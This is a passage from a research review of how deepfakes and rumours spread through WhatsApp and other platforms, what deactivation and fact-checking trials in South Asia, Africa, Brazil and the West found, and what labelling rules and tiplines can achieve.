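Many described sharing as a duty to protect others from scams or physical danger. One regarded passing on religious teaching as lasting charity. The same sense of duty could also stop them from sharing. Some feared that spreading a religious falsehood would be a sin, and others kept doubtful stories to themselves or corrected false ones they had passed on.

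A fake warning in a cloned voice could exploit this sense of duty, since someone who isn't sure whether a kidnapper is nearby may think it safer to warn the family. People might be more cautious about a fake sermon. Sohail and colleagues did not test either case, and what people say about their sharing may differ from what they do.

In a later exercise with ten participants, the researchers showed 12 invented social media posts. One participant believed a post about a politician because it fitted his reputation. Participants spotted an AI-generated video because the lips didn't match the voice. Every post was false, so the exercise could not measure how well participants tell true posts from false ones.

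In interviews and group discussions in four Indian states for *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, Banaji, Bhat and colleagues (2019) repeatedly heard that users decided whether to forward a message largely by who sent it. If they trusted the sender, they accepted even implausible messages. Respect for the sender often kept them from reporting a message they doubted.

However, trust in the sender did not explain the spread of every kind of rumour. Banaji and colleagues found that people spread falsehoods about Muslims and other minorities mostly out of prejudice and ideology, not because they lacked digital skill. Upper- and middle-caste Hindu men who were comfortable with technology were more likely than others to share them. The spread of rumours about child kidnappers depended more on fear of strangers and trust in the person or group that passed them on.

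If the same pattern holds for AI-made material, mainly people who already dislike Muslims would believe a deepfake of a Muslim politician, whoever sent it. Belief in a synthetic kidnapping alert would depend more on the sender. The Indian research took place before generative models were widely available, so this remains a prediction.

### Are these habits peculiar to any region?

Sohail and colleagues contrast their participants' sense of duty with the partisanship or lack of thought that Western researchers blame for sharing. They interviewed no Westerners, though, and a grandmother in Ohio may forward a scam warning for the same reason as a factory worker in Lahore. If researchers ask about partisanship in one country and family duty in another, they will find different motives because they asked different questions.

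In the United States, party loyalty affects whether people believe a political video is real. In the deepfake experiments by Barari, Lucas and Munger, Americans of different parties disagreed more about real videos than about deepfakes. They were more likely to call a real clip fake if it made their own side look bad, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. In the Kenyan experiment, a partisan difference appeared with deepfakes instead.

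The clips were different, so this contrast doesn't show that Kenyans are more partisan. The Kenyan clip showed candidates discussing corruption, which many voters might find plausible. The American deepfakes included one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation before the election, and 89% of participants recognized it as fake, which left little room for belief to differ by party.

PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on an experiment that used the same design in the United States and the Netherlands. More than 3,000 adults took part in three surveys over a week in 2021, and deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realised the videos were fake. The researchers chose these countries because American politics is more polarised and the Dutch trust the press more, so "Western" audiences may differ considerably from one another.

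Comparisons that include poorer countries are scarcer. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* used the same interviews with news users in Mexico, the United States and Britain, but its 45 participants were all digitally engaged. The headline quiz in 24 countries found that conservatives did worse overall, but this does not show that people on each side tend to believe claims that suit their politics. A better comparison would repeat the Kenyan experiment in, say, Brazil and Germany, with local candidates and the same corruption story.

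### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Distrust can also help politicians who have done something wrong, because they can falsely claim that genuine evidence is fake. The benefit a person gains from such a lie is called the "liar's dividend". These claims may become more plausible as more people learn about deepfakes.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a politician's real scandal through text or video, then read a response attributed to the politician. Some responses said there was so much misinformation that nobody could know what was true. Others blamed political opponents, which gives supporters a reason to rally around the politician.

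Both excuses increased support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal. They worked across party lines and were more effective than an apology or silence. They mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents helped in one study. The excuses did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some people may have rewarded the politician for fighting back while still believing the story.

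According to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, these surveys took place between 2020 and 2022, when fewer people had seen a convincing AI-made video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany real footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words (*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the claim rated the politician's leadership at 4.1 to 4.4 out of 7, compared with about 3 among those who read the apology.

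That is a large difference, but it doesn't necessarily mean that video has become less convincing since the American surveys. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, which would lower anyone's rating, whereas the American video experiments compared the excuse with silence. A politician may therefore do better by lying than by confessing, even if lying is no better than saying nothing.

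Dismissing a real recording as AI-generated can also fail. In July 2023, during Sudan's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a genuine leaked recording of him was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X and found that 91% expressed distrust and 2% accepted his claim. Many pointed to overlapping voices, local slang and inside jokes that they thought AI could not yet imitate. Others said that Ardol had always been dishonest.

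Most Sudanese users who replied to an actual deepfake also distrusted it. In March 2024, a news presenter posted a synthetic recording in which the army's leader seemed to order attacks on civilians. Mohamed examined 106 replies and found that about 82% expressed distrust. Only 10% of the reasons given concerned AI or fakery, while 37% concerned distrust of the presenter. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended the orders in it.

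The replies came from people who chose to comment in public, and Mohamed selected those with the most likes, so the percentages don't describe Sudanese opinion. The replies do show that people can reject a fake for reasons that wouldn't help them recognize another. An army supporter who dismissed this recording because of who posted it might believe a fake one from a pro-army account.

Sometimes the public doubts real footage without any prompting from the person in it. Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army spread a false rumour that Hemedti, the leader of the rival paramilitary force, had died, and claimed that videos of him were AI-made. The Sudanese fact-checkers at Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had since seen a video of him, and 47% either thought it was fake or were unsure, according to Mohamed. Many people wanted him dead, so loyalty probably contributed to the doubt,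 but the survey could not separate it from honest confusion.

### How to test whether trust is the cause

Grohmann and colleagues tried to measure how the liar's dividend works. Leadership ratings were 1.22 points higher after the deepfake claim than after the apology. The claim also made participants 0.94 points more inclined, on a seven-point scale, to think the video was manipulated. Each extra point of suspicion was associated with a rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying 0.94 by 0.22 gives 0.21 points, so suspicion of the video would account for about a sixth of the claim's effect on ratings.

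Even that sixth is uncertain, because the researchers randomized who read the claim but could not randomize who became suspicious. Participants who already liked the politician may have been more willing to call the video fake, in which case their good opinion caused their suspicion.

It is also hard to tell whether trust in the sender makes people believe stories in family chats, because people who trust a sender often share that person's religion, party and sources of news, and might have believed the story anyway. South African group members, for instance, seemed to give more credit to administrators' posts, but nobody randomly varied whether the same post came from an administrator or an ordinary member.

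Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing at random whether a message comes from a relative or a stranger, and whether it appears in a chat or on a feed. They could recruit people together with a relative they trust, and both would agree in advance to receive or forward test messages without knowing which were false. The falsehoods would have to be harmless, such as an invented bus route, and the researchers would correct them afterwards. In this invented result, the figures are the share of people who believed a false item:

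| | From a trusted relative | From a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| In a chat | 40% | 26% |
| On a feed | 38% | 24% |

In everyday life, people might mostly see such items from relatives in chats and from strangers on feeds. A simple survey would then show a gap of 16 percentage points (40% against 24%), and readers might blame WhatsApp for it. The experiment shows that the sender accounts for 14 of those points and the app for only 2.

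People might also believe a relative's message more because they pay more attention to it. To test whether trust is the reason, the researchers could remind a random half of the participants of false stories the relative had forwarded. If trust matters, the reminder should reduce belief. They could run the test with cloned voices and with text from a language model, and include true items to check that the reminder doesn't just make people doubt everything.

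Researchers cannot assign people to a party, but they can choose at random which politician appears in a deepfake. If each party's supporters dismissed the clip when it showed their own candidate but believed it when it showed the rival, general gullibility could not explain the pattern, because how easily the same people were fooled would depend on which politician they saw.

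## Does exposure through messaging apps change beliefs or votes?

Before elections in Brazil, India and South Africa, researchers paid people to cut back on WhatsApp. Participants recalled fewer false rumours, but they were no better at telling true stories from false ones, and their political attitudes hardly changed. Trials with Facebook and Instagram in the United States and France had broadly similar results. Large short-term effects therefore look unlikely, but the WhatsApp trials could easily have missed small ones. None of the trials separated AI-made content from other content.

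### Why researchers leave WhatsApp switched on

If a survey finds that people who get political news on WhatsApp believe more rumours, the reason may be that they joined political groups because they already believed such things. A field experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who cuts back on WhatsApp, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. Such experiments also test whatever participants' own contacts send them over several weeks, whereas the survey experiments with deepfakes tested a clip that researchers had picked.

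Most potential participants already have the app, so researchers pay some of them to give it up. This works for Facebook because people can leave it for a month without much trouble. In a talk on the WhatsApp trials, *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, Ventura (2025) explains that WhatsApp is more deeply embedded in people's personal and working lives, and that they use it for much besides politics. A trader who takes orders through WhatsApp, for example, would lose customers by giving it up. Results from people who could happily delete the app would be a poor guide to its effects on people who depend on it.

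Some researchers have planned experiments that restrict access to WhatsApp. UBC's *WhatsApp with India?* (2021) announced an experiment that would pay people in West Bengal to delete the app for two months before a state election, but no results have turned up. Muchtar and Resosudarmo (2026), in *What's up without WhatsApp?*, registered a far less restrictive trial on three remote Indonesian islands. It blocks the app for four hours a day over six days and concerns friendships and well-being, not misinformation.

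### Three weeks without pictures or voice notes

In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, a study of Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users and asked a random group to turn off automatic downloads of images, audio and video for three weeks. These participants also agreed not to open such files on purpose, but they could still read and send text. The researchers monitored whether they complied.

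A few days after the vote, all participants read eight headlines, four true and four false, and said whether they had seen each story before and whether they thought it was true. Those who had avoided media files recalled 0.38 standard deviations fewer false stories. They also recalled fewer true stories, but the drop was much smaller, so they had probably been getting more rumours than news from pictures, audio and video.

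Participants knew what they had given up, and some may have assumed they had missed a story when they had forgotten it. But that would have lowered recall of both true and false stories, so it can't easily explain why recall of false stories fell further.

Avoiding media files did not significantly change how accurately people judged the headlines, their political polarisation or their well-being. People can reject a rumour they have seen before, and they can believe a new one because it fits what they already think of a candidate.

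The average effect may hide a difference between groups of participants. Those who had previously received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who had rarely received any became worse. Perhaps the first group mainly lost misinformation, while the second lost the occasional useful item. However, this result is exploratory. *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) presents it separately from the preregistered results and describes the whole study as low-powered. Chance differences between subgroups are common in a sample of this size.

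### A larger trial in India, South Africa and Brazil

The team repeated the experiment in 2024 with more people and a stricter option. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, by Rajeshwari Majumdar, Tiago Ventura and colleagues, covers India's general election, South Africa's national election and Brazil's local elections. Of the 2,426 people who enrolled, 2,220 completed the study (653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil).

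One group in the trial avoided images, audio and video for the four weeks before the election. Another limited all use of WhatsApp to 10 minutes a day, according to the paper's abstract and University of Maryland's *GEIS Affiliates Awarded Best Paper in Political Behavior at MPSA*, or to five, according to the researchers' slides from spring 2025. The control group changed its behaviour for only three days.

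The restrictions reduced participants' exposure to misinformation and to uncivil political discussion, but participants also followed real political news less closely. Their judgements of which headlines were true did not become more accurate. The researchers also found no meaningful change in how participants felt about rival parties and their leaders, or about other ethnic or religious groups.

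Well-being improved this time, particularly among people who replaced WhatsApp with offline activities. The researchers did not assign those activities at random, so happier people may have been more likely to choose them.

In these trials, the time limit comes closest to testing the effect of false text, because the media arm did not restrict text messages. But people limited to 10 minutes a day also missed family news, corrections and ordinary conversation, so even a clear change in their beliefs would not have shown that false text was responsible.

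### Facebook and Instagram in the United States and France

The largest comparable trial took place before the 2020 American presidential election. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to do so for one week.

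People who left Facebook knew less about recent events, by 0.098 standard deviations. They seemed slightly better at telling true claims from circulating misinformation, by 0.042 standard deviations, but this improvement was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. It was also less than a tenth of the gap between college graduates and other participants. Leaving either platform had no significant effect on polarisation or turnout.

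The estimate for votes is harder to dismiss. Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Donald Trump by the equivalent of 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden. This result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but it might have come from campaign posts or ordinary discussion as easily as from misinformation.

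*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial with 2,246 people in France before the 2022 presidential election. Those who had agreed to leave Facebook knew slightly less about politics and were no less polarised. They were just as likely to believe false headlines, but the researchers had written these headlines in the style of fake news, so no one could have seen them on Facebook. The result therefore concerns general gullibility. Compliance was also patchy, with only 38% of people in the basic deactivation group saying midway through that they were not checking Facebook at all.

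| Trial | What participants gave up | False stories | Real news | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2022 | WhatsApp media files | Recalled fewer; accuracy unchanged | Recalled slightly less | No clear change |
| India, South Africa and Brazil, 2024 | WhatsApp media files, or all but 10 minutes a day | Saw fewer; accuracy unchanged | Saw less | No clear change |
| United States, 2020 | Facebook | Possibly believed fewer | Knew less | No clear change |
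| France, 2022 | Facebook | Belief unchanged | Knew less | No clear change |

The results look much the same in both settings, including the gain in well-being. In the United States, Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025) report in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* that emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations when users deactivated Facebook and by 0.041 when they deactivated Instagram.

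The trials' similar results don't show that chats and feeds have similar effects, because the trials restricted different things. The American and French participants gave up a feed but could still use private messaging, while the WhatsApp participants lost part of their chats but kept all their feeds. Nobody has run the WhatsApp trial in a Western country. *Deactivation Experiment*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, describes a plan to reduce social media use in 23 countries and test whether the effects vary with income, inequality and democracy. This would help separate the effects of country and platform if the researchers also distinguished messaging apps from feeds.

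### How small an effect could these trials detect?

When a trial finds no significant change, the true effect may be zero or merely too small to stand out from the ordinary differences between people. For two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the smallest difference that researchers can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is about:

2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

"Reliably" here means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (from the threshold) and 0.84 (from the 80%). Muchtar and Resosudarmo expect 432 people in each arm of their Indonesian trial and give a detectable difference of 0.19, which matches the formula.

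- WhatsApp in three countries, with 740 people per arm: 0.15
- the Indian part of that trial alone, with about 218 per arm: 0.27
- WhatsApp in Brazil in 2022, with about 350 per arm: 0.21
- Facebook in the United States, with about 4,900 and 12,900 people completing the final survey: 0.05

The WhatsApp figures rest on the assumption that the arms were equal in size, because the researchers' slides give participant numbers only by country. The 0.15 would be the same if the control group were twice as large as each of the other two. Researchers can detect somewhat smaller effects by adjusting for the opinions people held beforehand. Participants who break the rules make effects harder to detect, because they make the two groups more alike.

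For a yes-or-no choice on which people are evenly split, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations amounts to about 7 percentage points. The American vote estimate corresponds to a change of 1.16 points in Trump's share of the two-party vote. A WhatsApp trial would need about 29,000 people per arm to reliably detect a change of that size. The outcomes listed for the 2024 trial include feelings about candidates but not how people voted.

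A partial restriction would also be expected to have only small effects on belief, even if rumours persuade people. Suppose that 50% of the control group and 35% of the restricted group saw each of four rumours, and that seeing a rumour makes people 10 percentage points more likely to believe it. The restriction would reduce belief in each rumour by only 1.5 points (0.15 × 0.10). The average number of rumours believed would fall by 0.06, or about 0.06 standard deviations if the standard deviation is about one rumour. The three-country trial would probably not detect an effect this small.

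### What happens when people join a party's groups?

The economist Kevin Carney reversed the design in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters* (2023). Before the 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, he showed 3,056 WhatsApp users a link to a group run by one of the two main parties. He then randomly assigned the 1,491 who clicked to join the party's group, a copy that contained only party officials' posts, or no group.

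About four weeks later, members of the full groups were 0.17 standard deviations better at telling true news from false. Most of the gain came from greater confidence in true stories about the party whose group they had joined. Their belief in circulating rumours fell slightly, if at all.

The full groups also moved members' preferences towards the party by 0.07 standard deviations on average, and by 0.20 among people who started out neutral. Members were 2.4 percentage points more likely to say they had voted for the party, but this difference was not statistically significant. About 410 people per arm completed the final survey, so the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points.

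Party officials' posts alone had no significant effect on knowledge or preferences. The full groups averaged 113 posts a day, only seven of them from officials, and members paid more attention to messages there than in the copies. So other members seem to have made the groups persuasive, even though most were strangers. A party could use a language model to imitate such members. Carney did not test this, and his experiment took place before it was easy to do.

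Party organisers ran these groups and invited the public to join, so members may have behaved unusually well. The participants were also highly educated, and only 7% were women, so the result may not hold for a village group whose members read little.

### Is the effect of media usually small?

Ventura and Tucker see their results as support for the "minimal effects" view, an old idea in communication research. It holds that media exposure seldom changes many people's political attitudes, because people interpret new messages in light of their existing loyalties.

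Studies of Western feeds other than the deactivation trials also support this view. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers showed 23,377 American users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources during the 2020 campaign. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, tracked Americans' use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram during the 2020 election and the pandemic. People who spent more time on these platforms were no worse at telling true claims from false ones. This study did not assign use at random, so it is weaker evidence about cause.

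Other experiments have changed attitudes by altering what people see rather than how much they see. In summer 2024, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) varied the amount of hostile political content in the X feeds of 1,256 users. Although the experiment lasted only ten days, including a baseline period before the feeds changed, it altered how users felt about political opponents. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking feeds on 9,386 users and also found a significant effect on polarisation.

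Someone who gives up an app loses both useful and harmful content, and the effects of those losses may partly cancel out. Some kinds of message could therefore have a real effect even though there was no change in the WhatsApp trials. The ranking experiments changed the mix of content people saw, but an equivalent test on WhatsApp would be difficult because the app has no ranking to change.

### Years of exposure, rare violence and AI

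The longest of the WhatsApp trials lasted four weeks. Many participants had presumably spent years in the same groups, and a month's break may do little to undo what they learned there. Everyone around them also stayed on the app, so a man who never opened the video of a supposed kidnapper could still hear about it from his wife. If the whole town had cut back, the rumour might never have reached either of them.

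Averages are also a poor guide to harm that involves few people. If 5% of participants had become more hostile to Muslims by a full standard deviation, the average would have moved by only 0.05 standard deviations. Violence is rarer still, and trials of this size can't rule out the kind that people in India fear most from WhatsApp rumours. Even if none of the 740 people in one arm joined a mob, the true rate could be as high as about 4 in 1,000, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of people observed. That would be 100 people, more than enough to form a lynch mob, in a town of 25,000.

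All this research probably includes few people who read little. Majumdar and colleagues ran their trials online, and Carney recruited participants through Facebook advertisements that led to an online survey. Voice notes and videos may matter more to someone who cannot read the news, so avoiding them might change that person's beliefs more, for better or worse.

The 2022 trial in Brazil ended before ChatGPT was released. The Indian part of the later trial took place in spring 2024, when AI-made images were about 1.1% of all images in the groups studied in Uttar Pradesh. If participants' chats were similar, those who avoided media files missed roughly 90 ordinary images for every AI-made one. It would then have been impossible to separate any effect of the AI images from the effects of everything else they missed.

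A better test could build on Carney's copied groups. Researchers could create sets of three groups that receive the same posts, except that one also gets a few harmless false stories written by people and another gets a language model's versions of them. Comparing each with the third group would show how much either version had changed beliefs. Researchers could repeat the test with cloned voices and with social media feeds, in a Western country as well as in India.

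## Do the remedies tested in the West work in messaging apps?

Labels, removal and lower ranking mostly fail in encrypted chats, because a company can't apply them without knowing what a message contains. Lessons and regular fact-checks can work there, and in trials in Pakistan and South Africa they made people slightly better at recognising falsehoods. Neither trial tested AI-made fakes, and a larger Pakistani trial that covered deepfakes has no published results.

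### What a company can do without reading messages

On Facebook, Meta can attach a warning to a false video, show it to fewer people or remove it. In April 2025, Meta stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States and began testing a system there that relies on users, but it kept the fact-checkers in other countries, according to *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025). Facebook users in the United States and Kenya may therefore see different warnings, while WhatsApp users in both countries see none.

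WhatsApp can still act on information other than a message's content, as it does when it limits the forwarding of messages that have already been forwarded many times. A phone could also check content without revealing it to the company. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) mentions a proposal for phones to compute a short digital fingerprint of each image and compare it with those of images that fact-checkers have already debunked.

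This scheme would work well against old photographs and recycled rumours. It would work less well against AI-generated content, because a generative model can quickly make a new version of a picture with a different fingerprint, and a language model can reword a text just as easily. It would also let whoever controls the list flag other images, such as a protest poster.

### Marks added by the generator

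Companies that run generative models can mark what the models produce. They can add metadata, which is a record in the file of how the picture or recording was made, and a watermark, which is a slight change to the pixels or sound that software can recognise.

Metadata is lost whenever an app saves a new copy of a picture without it, and a screenshot never has it. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture, though heavy compression or cropping can damage it. It is unclear how often metadata or watermarks survive typical sharing on WhatsApp, where people crop and write over pictures as well as forward them.

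Many deepfake images lack a watermark or enough metadata for reliable detection, according to *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025). Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave both out. Text is even harder to mark, because copying a message removes any metadata and a short message has little room for a watermark.

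Even if all AI-made content were labelled correctly, the labels would not show which content was false. In the Uttar Pradesh groups, most labels would have appeared on greetings, images of gods and decoration. Old photographs with false captions would have had no label, which some users might have taken as a sign that they were genuine.

### New rules in India and Brazil

India now requires such marks. Under rules it announced in February 2026, platforms must ensure that AI-made or AI-altered audio-visual content has a visible or audible label and metadata about its origin, according to *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026), an explainer from CCIA, a technology industry group. Large platforms must also ask users to declare AI-made content and verify those declarations, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. DW reports that platforms now have three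 hours, down from 36, to remove content when the authorities request it.

As written, the rules seem to cover WhatsApp. They apply to "intermediaries", which include anyone who receives, stores or sends electronic records for another person, according to Freshfields, another law firm. But Meta cannot see the videos in private chats, so it cannot verify what users declare about them or find copies that the authorities want removed.

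The rules are easier to enforce in the tools people use to create content. DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) describes the labelling duty as applying to services that offer tools for creating or spreading AI-made content. Meta could label a picture when its assistant makes it, before the user sends it. But a rumour written by a language model would need no label, because the requirement concerns audio-visual content.

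Brazil puts more of the responsibility on campaigners. In March 2026, its electoral court approved rules that apply to candidates and parties (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). According to the newspaper O Popular, campaigns should label AI-made text as well as video, photographs and audio.

The rules also explicitly include messaging services. Under a resolution by TSE (2026), the electoral court, using such a service to spread falsehoods that harm or help a candidate counts as misuse of the media, as does unlawful use of AI-made content. Another TSE text bans new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or statements of candidates or public figures from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. TSE says the ban applies even to labeled content.

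This approach suits encrypted chats better, because a judge can act without Meta reading any messages. A group member can hand over the message and identify the campaign worker who sent it. But that member has to be willing to report a neighbour or fellow supporter, and a forwarded message may not reveal who started it. An anonymous account in a group that only looks independent of the party would be especially hard to punish. The 72-hour ban is also harder to enforce in chats, because the service or a court can have a public post removed but cannot easily find every private copy of a clip before people vote.

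### What a tipline can reach

Even when nobody outside a chat can see a message, a member can send it to a fact-checker. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened a WhatsApp tipline for this purpose in March 2024, shortly before the general election. The tipline accepts audio and video that people suspect is wholly or partly AI-generated.

A chatbot takes the submission and offers short videos in four languages on how to spot synthetic media. Staff then review the file. If they suspect AI, they run it through several detection tools, and if at least three indicate manipulation, they ask outside forensic experts to examine it. The unit publishes a report and sends it to the person who submitted the file. In *Year of elections*, the unit's head, Raina, explains that the unit establishes whether a recording is synthetic, not whether its claim is true, so it adds relevant fact-checks from 12 partner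 organisations. The unit also reported misuse to the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, which banned a series of users.

The three-tool rule should reduce false accusations, but it could also let some fakes through. Raina acknowledges that tools struggle with AI-made speech, especially when it is mixed with music or background noise. A media scholar in Pakistan told Mazhar that AI fact-checking software also remains largely ineffective in Urdu, Punjabi, Pashto and Balochi, so fact-checkers there still rely on slower human analysis.

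By the end of the 2024 election, the unit had received only hundreds of different audio and video files. India has more than 400 million WhatsApp users, so even if 1,000 different people had each sent a file, they would have made up only about one user in 400,000. More people will have read the unit's reports on its website or through its partners, but those readers had not necessarily received the fakes.

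Tiplines for text have similar limits. Shahi and Hale studied 580 text messages that 451 people sent to Indian fact-checkers around the 2021 state elections. About 66% of the messages were outside the fact-checkers' scope or did not contain enough information to check. Checking a new claim usually took a couple of days, and by then most images in public political groups have stopped circulating. For an old rumour, a tipline can return an existing fact-check immediately.

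The person who receives a fact-check can also pass it on. Shahi and Hale cite research by Pasquetto and colleagues in which WhatsApp users often shared corrections that came from someone close to them. A single submission could therefore correct a whole family, but only if someone shares the result. Sceptical comments similarly reduced the damage from a deepfake in Kenya.

### A video and a conversation in Lahore

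Education avoids the problem of access because people can apply what they learn to any message they receive. In *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, Ali and Qazi (2021) recruited 750 people, 96% of them WhatsApp users, from low- and middle-income areas of Lahore. They randomly assigned small neighbourhoods, each with five participants, to one of three groups.

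One group watched a three-minute video in Urdu that advised people to recognise false news by looking for a missing or untrustworthy source, poor quality (such as altered pictures or incorrect language) and content that tries to provoke strong emotions. Another group watched the same video and then went through three false stories they had judged earlier with a fieldworker, who told them whether they had been right and pointed out what could have shown that each story was false. The remaining group received no lesson.

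The video alone had no significant effect. Adding feedback made people better at identifying false news by 0.14 standard deviations. For a true-or-false answer, that is at most about 7 percentage points, or less than one extra story identified correctly out of the 11 false ones in the two later surveys. The effect did not fade between those surveys. It was 0.12 standard deviations about a week after the lesson and 0.15 several weeks later.

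Participants who received feedback did slightly worse on true news, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all the stories, they improved by 0.076 standard deviations, which was significant only at a looser threshold than usual. Men accounted for most of the gain. Women became more likely to call both false and true stories fake, which suggests that the lesson made them more suspicious without making them better at telling true from false. The women had less digital experience, which may partly explain this.

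People with strong digital skills gained almost twice as much as the average participant. Those with weak skills gained about 0.07 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. The lesson may therefore have widened the gap between the two groups, although it was meant to close it. The researchers played each story aloud in Urdu so that participants did not have to read it, but the most common level of schooling was 12 years, so people who cannot read might respond differently.

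Indian trials had weaker results. In one that Ali and Qazi describe, Badrinathan taught people in person to use a fact-checking site and to search for the origin of an image, with no significant effect. Guess and colleagues tested tips in the United States and India. The tips helped highly educated Indians online by 0.11 standard deviations, but the benefit declined over time. They did not help a rural group who heard them from fieldworkers. The difference could come from the audience or from the way they received the tips. Either way, the same lesson can work for some people in India and fail for others, so whether a setting is Western is a poor guide to what will work there. Sohail and colleagues note that projects in poorer countries often report limited success, particularly with marginalised communities.

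### Six months of fact-checks in South Africa

In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-checks*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2024) worked with the fact-checking organisation Africa Check to test an intervention longer than a single lesson. Participants received three fact-checks by WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. Some received a one-sentence summary of each with a link. Others received a podcast of six to eight minutes, a shorter version, or a version in which the hosts expressed sympathy for people whose fears had led them to believe a rumour. A control group received nothing.

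Most participants who received fact-checks could earn extra money by answering monthly quizzes about them. The table shows the effects for this group, in standard deviations, compared with the control group. None of the stories or conspiracy theories in the final survey had appeared in the fact-checks.

| Format | Telling true stories from false | Doubting conspiracy theories | Sharing social media content |
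|---|---|---|---|
| Text summary | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Short podcast | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Long podcast | 0.00 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Empathetic podcast | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.07 |

On average, the fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true stories from false by 0.06 standard deviations. The improvement came from greater doubt about false stories, while belief in true ones did not systematically change.

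The text summary's success is surprising, since the podcast groups also received a text message with the conclusions. Perhaps they thought of the fact-checks as something they had to find time to hear. The advantage of text over the ordinary podcasts may be partly due to chance, but the empathetic podcast clearly did better than the other podcasts. This second finding is also more useful for people who cannot read, although the participants in this study could read. They were 28 years old on average, understood English and had mostly attended secondary school.

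Money made a large difference to how much people learned. Knowledge of the fact-checks rose by 0.41 standard deviations among people given paid quizzes on them, compared with 0.13 among those quizzed on popular culture. The popular-culture group became no more doubtful of conspiracy theories. Their estimated improvement in telling true stories from false was also 0.06, but the group was too small for the researchers to distinguish this from no effect. About half of the 8,947 people who enrolled did not complete the final survey, and those who stayed were unusually engaged. A free fact-checking service that did not pay its users might therefore have a smaller effect.

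### How American training compares

Neither trial taught people to recognise synthetic images. Geissler and colleagues tested such training with 1,200 Americans, who judged ten deepfake images and five real ones after one of five kinds of training or none. The table shows the share of images people classified correctly.

| Training | Fakes | Real images | Fakes, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
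| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Feedback without tips | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |

Tips with examples raised the detection of fakes by 13 percentage points. A game, an explanation of how image generators work, and feedback without tips had no significant effect. Feedback did help in Lahore, perhaps because the Pakistani fieldworkers also explained why a story was suspect, while the American feedback told people only whether they were right.

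The 13 points amount to about 0.55 standard deviations, four times the effect in Lahore. Much of that difference may come from timing, since the Americans took the test immediately after training. Two weeks later, their advantage had fallen to about 5 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, and was no longer statistically significant. With only about 130 people left in each group, the researchers could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 8 points. The tasks also differed, since one study tested whether people could recognise synthetic images and the other tested how well they judged news stories.

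People who saw the examples did 4 points worse on real images. This difference may have been due to chance, but even a small decline could matter in an ordinary chat, where almost all images are genuine. If someone with the trained group's accuracy looked at 10,000 images from Uttar Pradesh, 110 of them AI-made, they would catch about 14 more fakes than an untrained person but wrongly doubt about 390 more genuine images. Both numbers would probably be lower in practice, because people are likely to be less suspicious in a chat than in a test where two-thirds of the images are fake. Even so, a lesson for such chats needs to protect trust in genuine images.

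Ali and colleagues planned a trial of 2,800 people in Lahore that could have provided a closer comparison, but no results have turned up. They planned to give each of four lessons to 700 people. One lesson taught that deepfakes exist and that people should pay attention to accuracy. The others covered tips for spotting false news, the strategies of people who create misinformation, and how to use a fact-checking service. With groups of this size, the researchers could have reliably detected an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, roughly the size of the feedback effect in the earlier Lahore trial.

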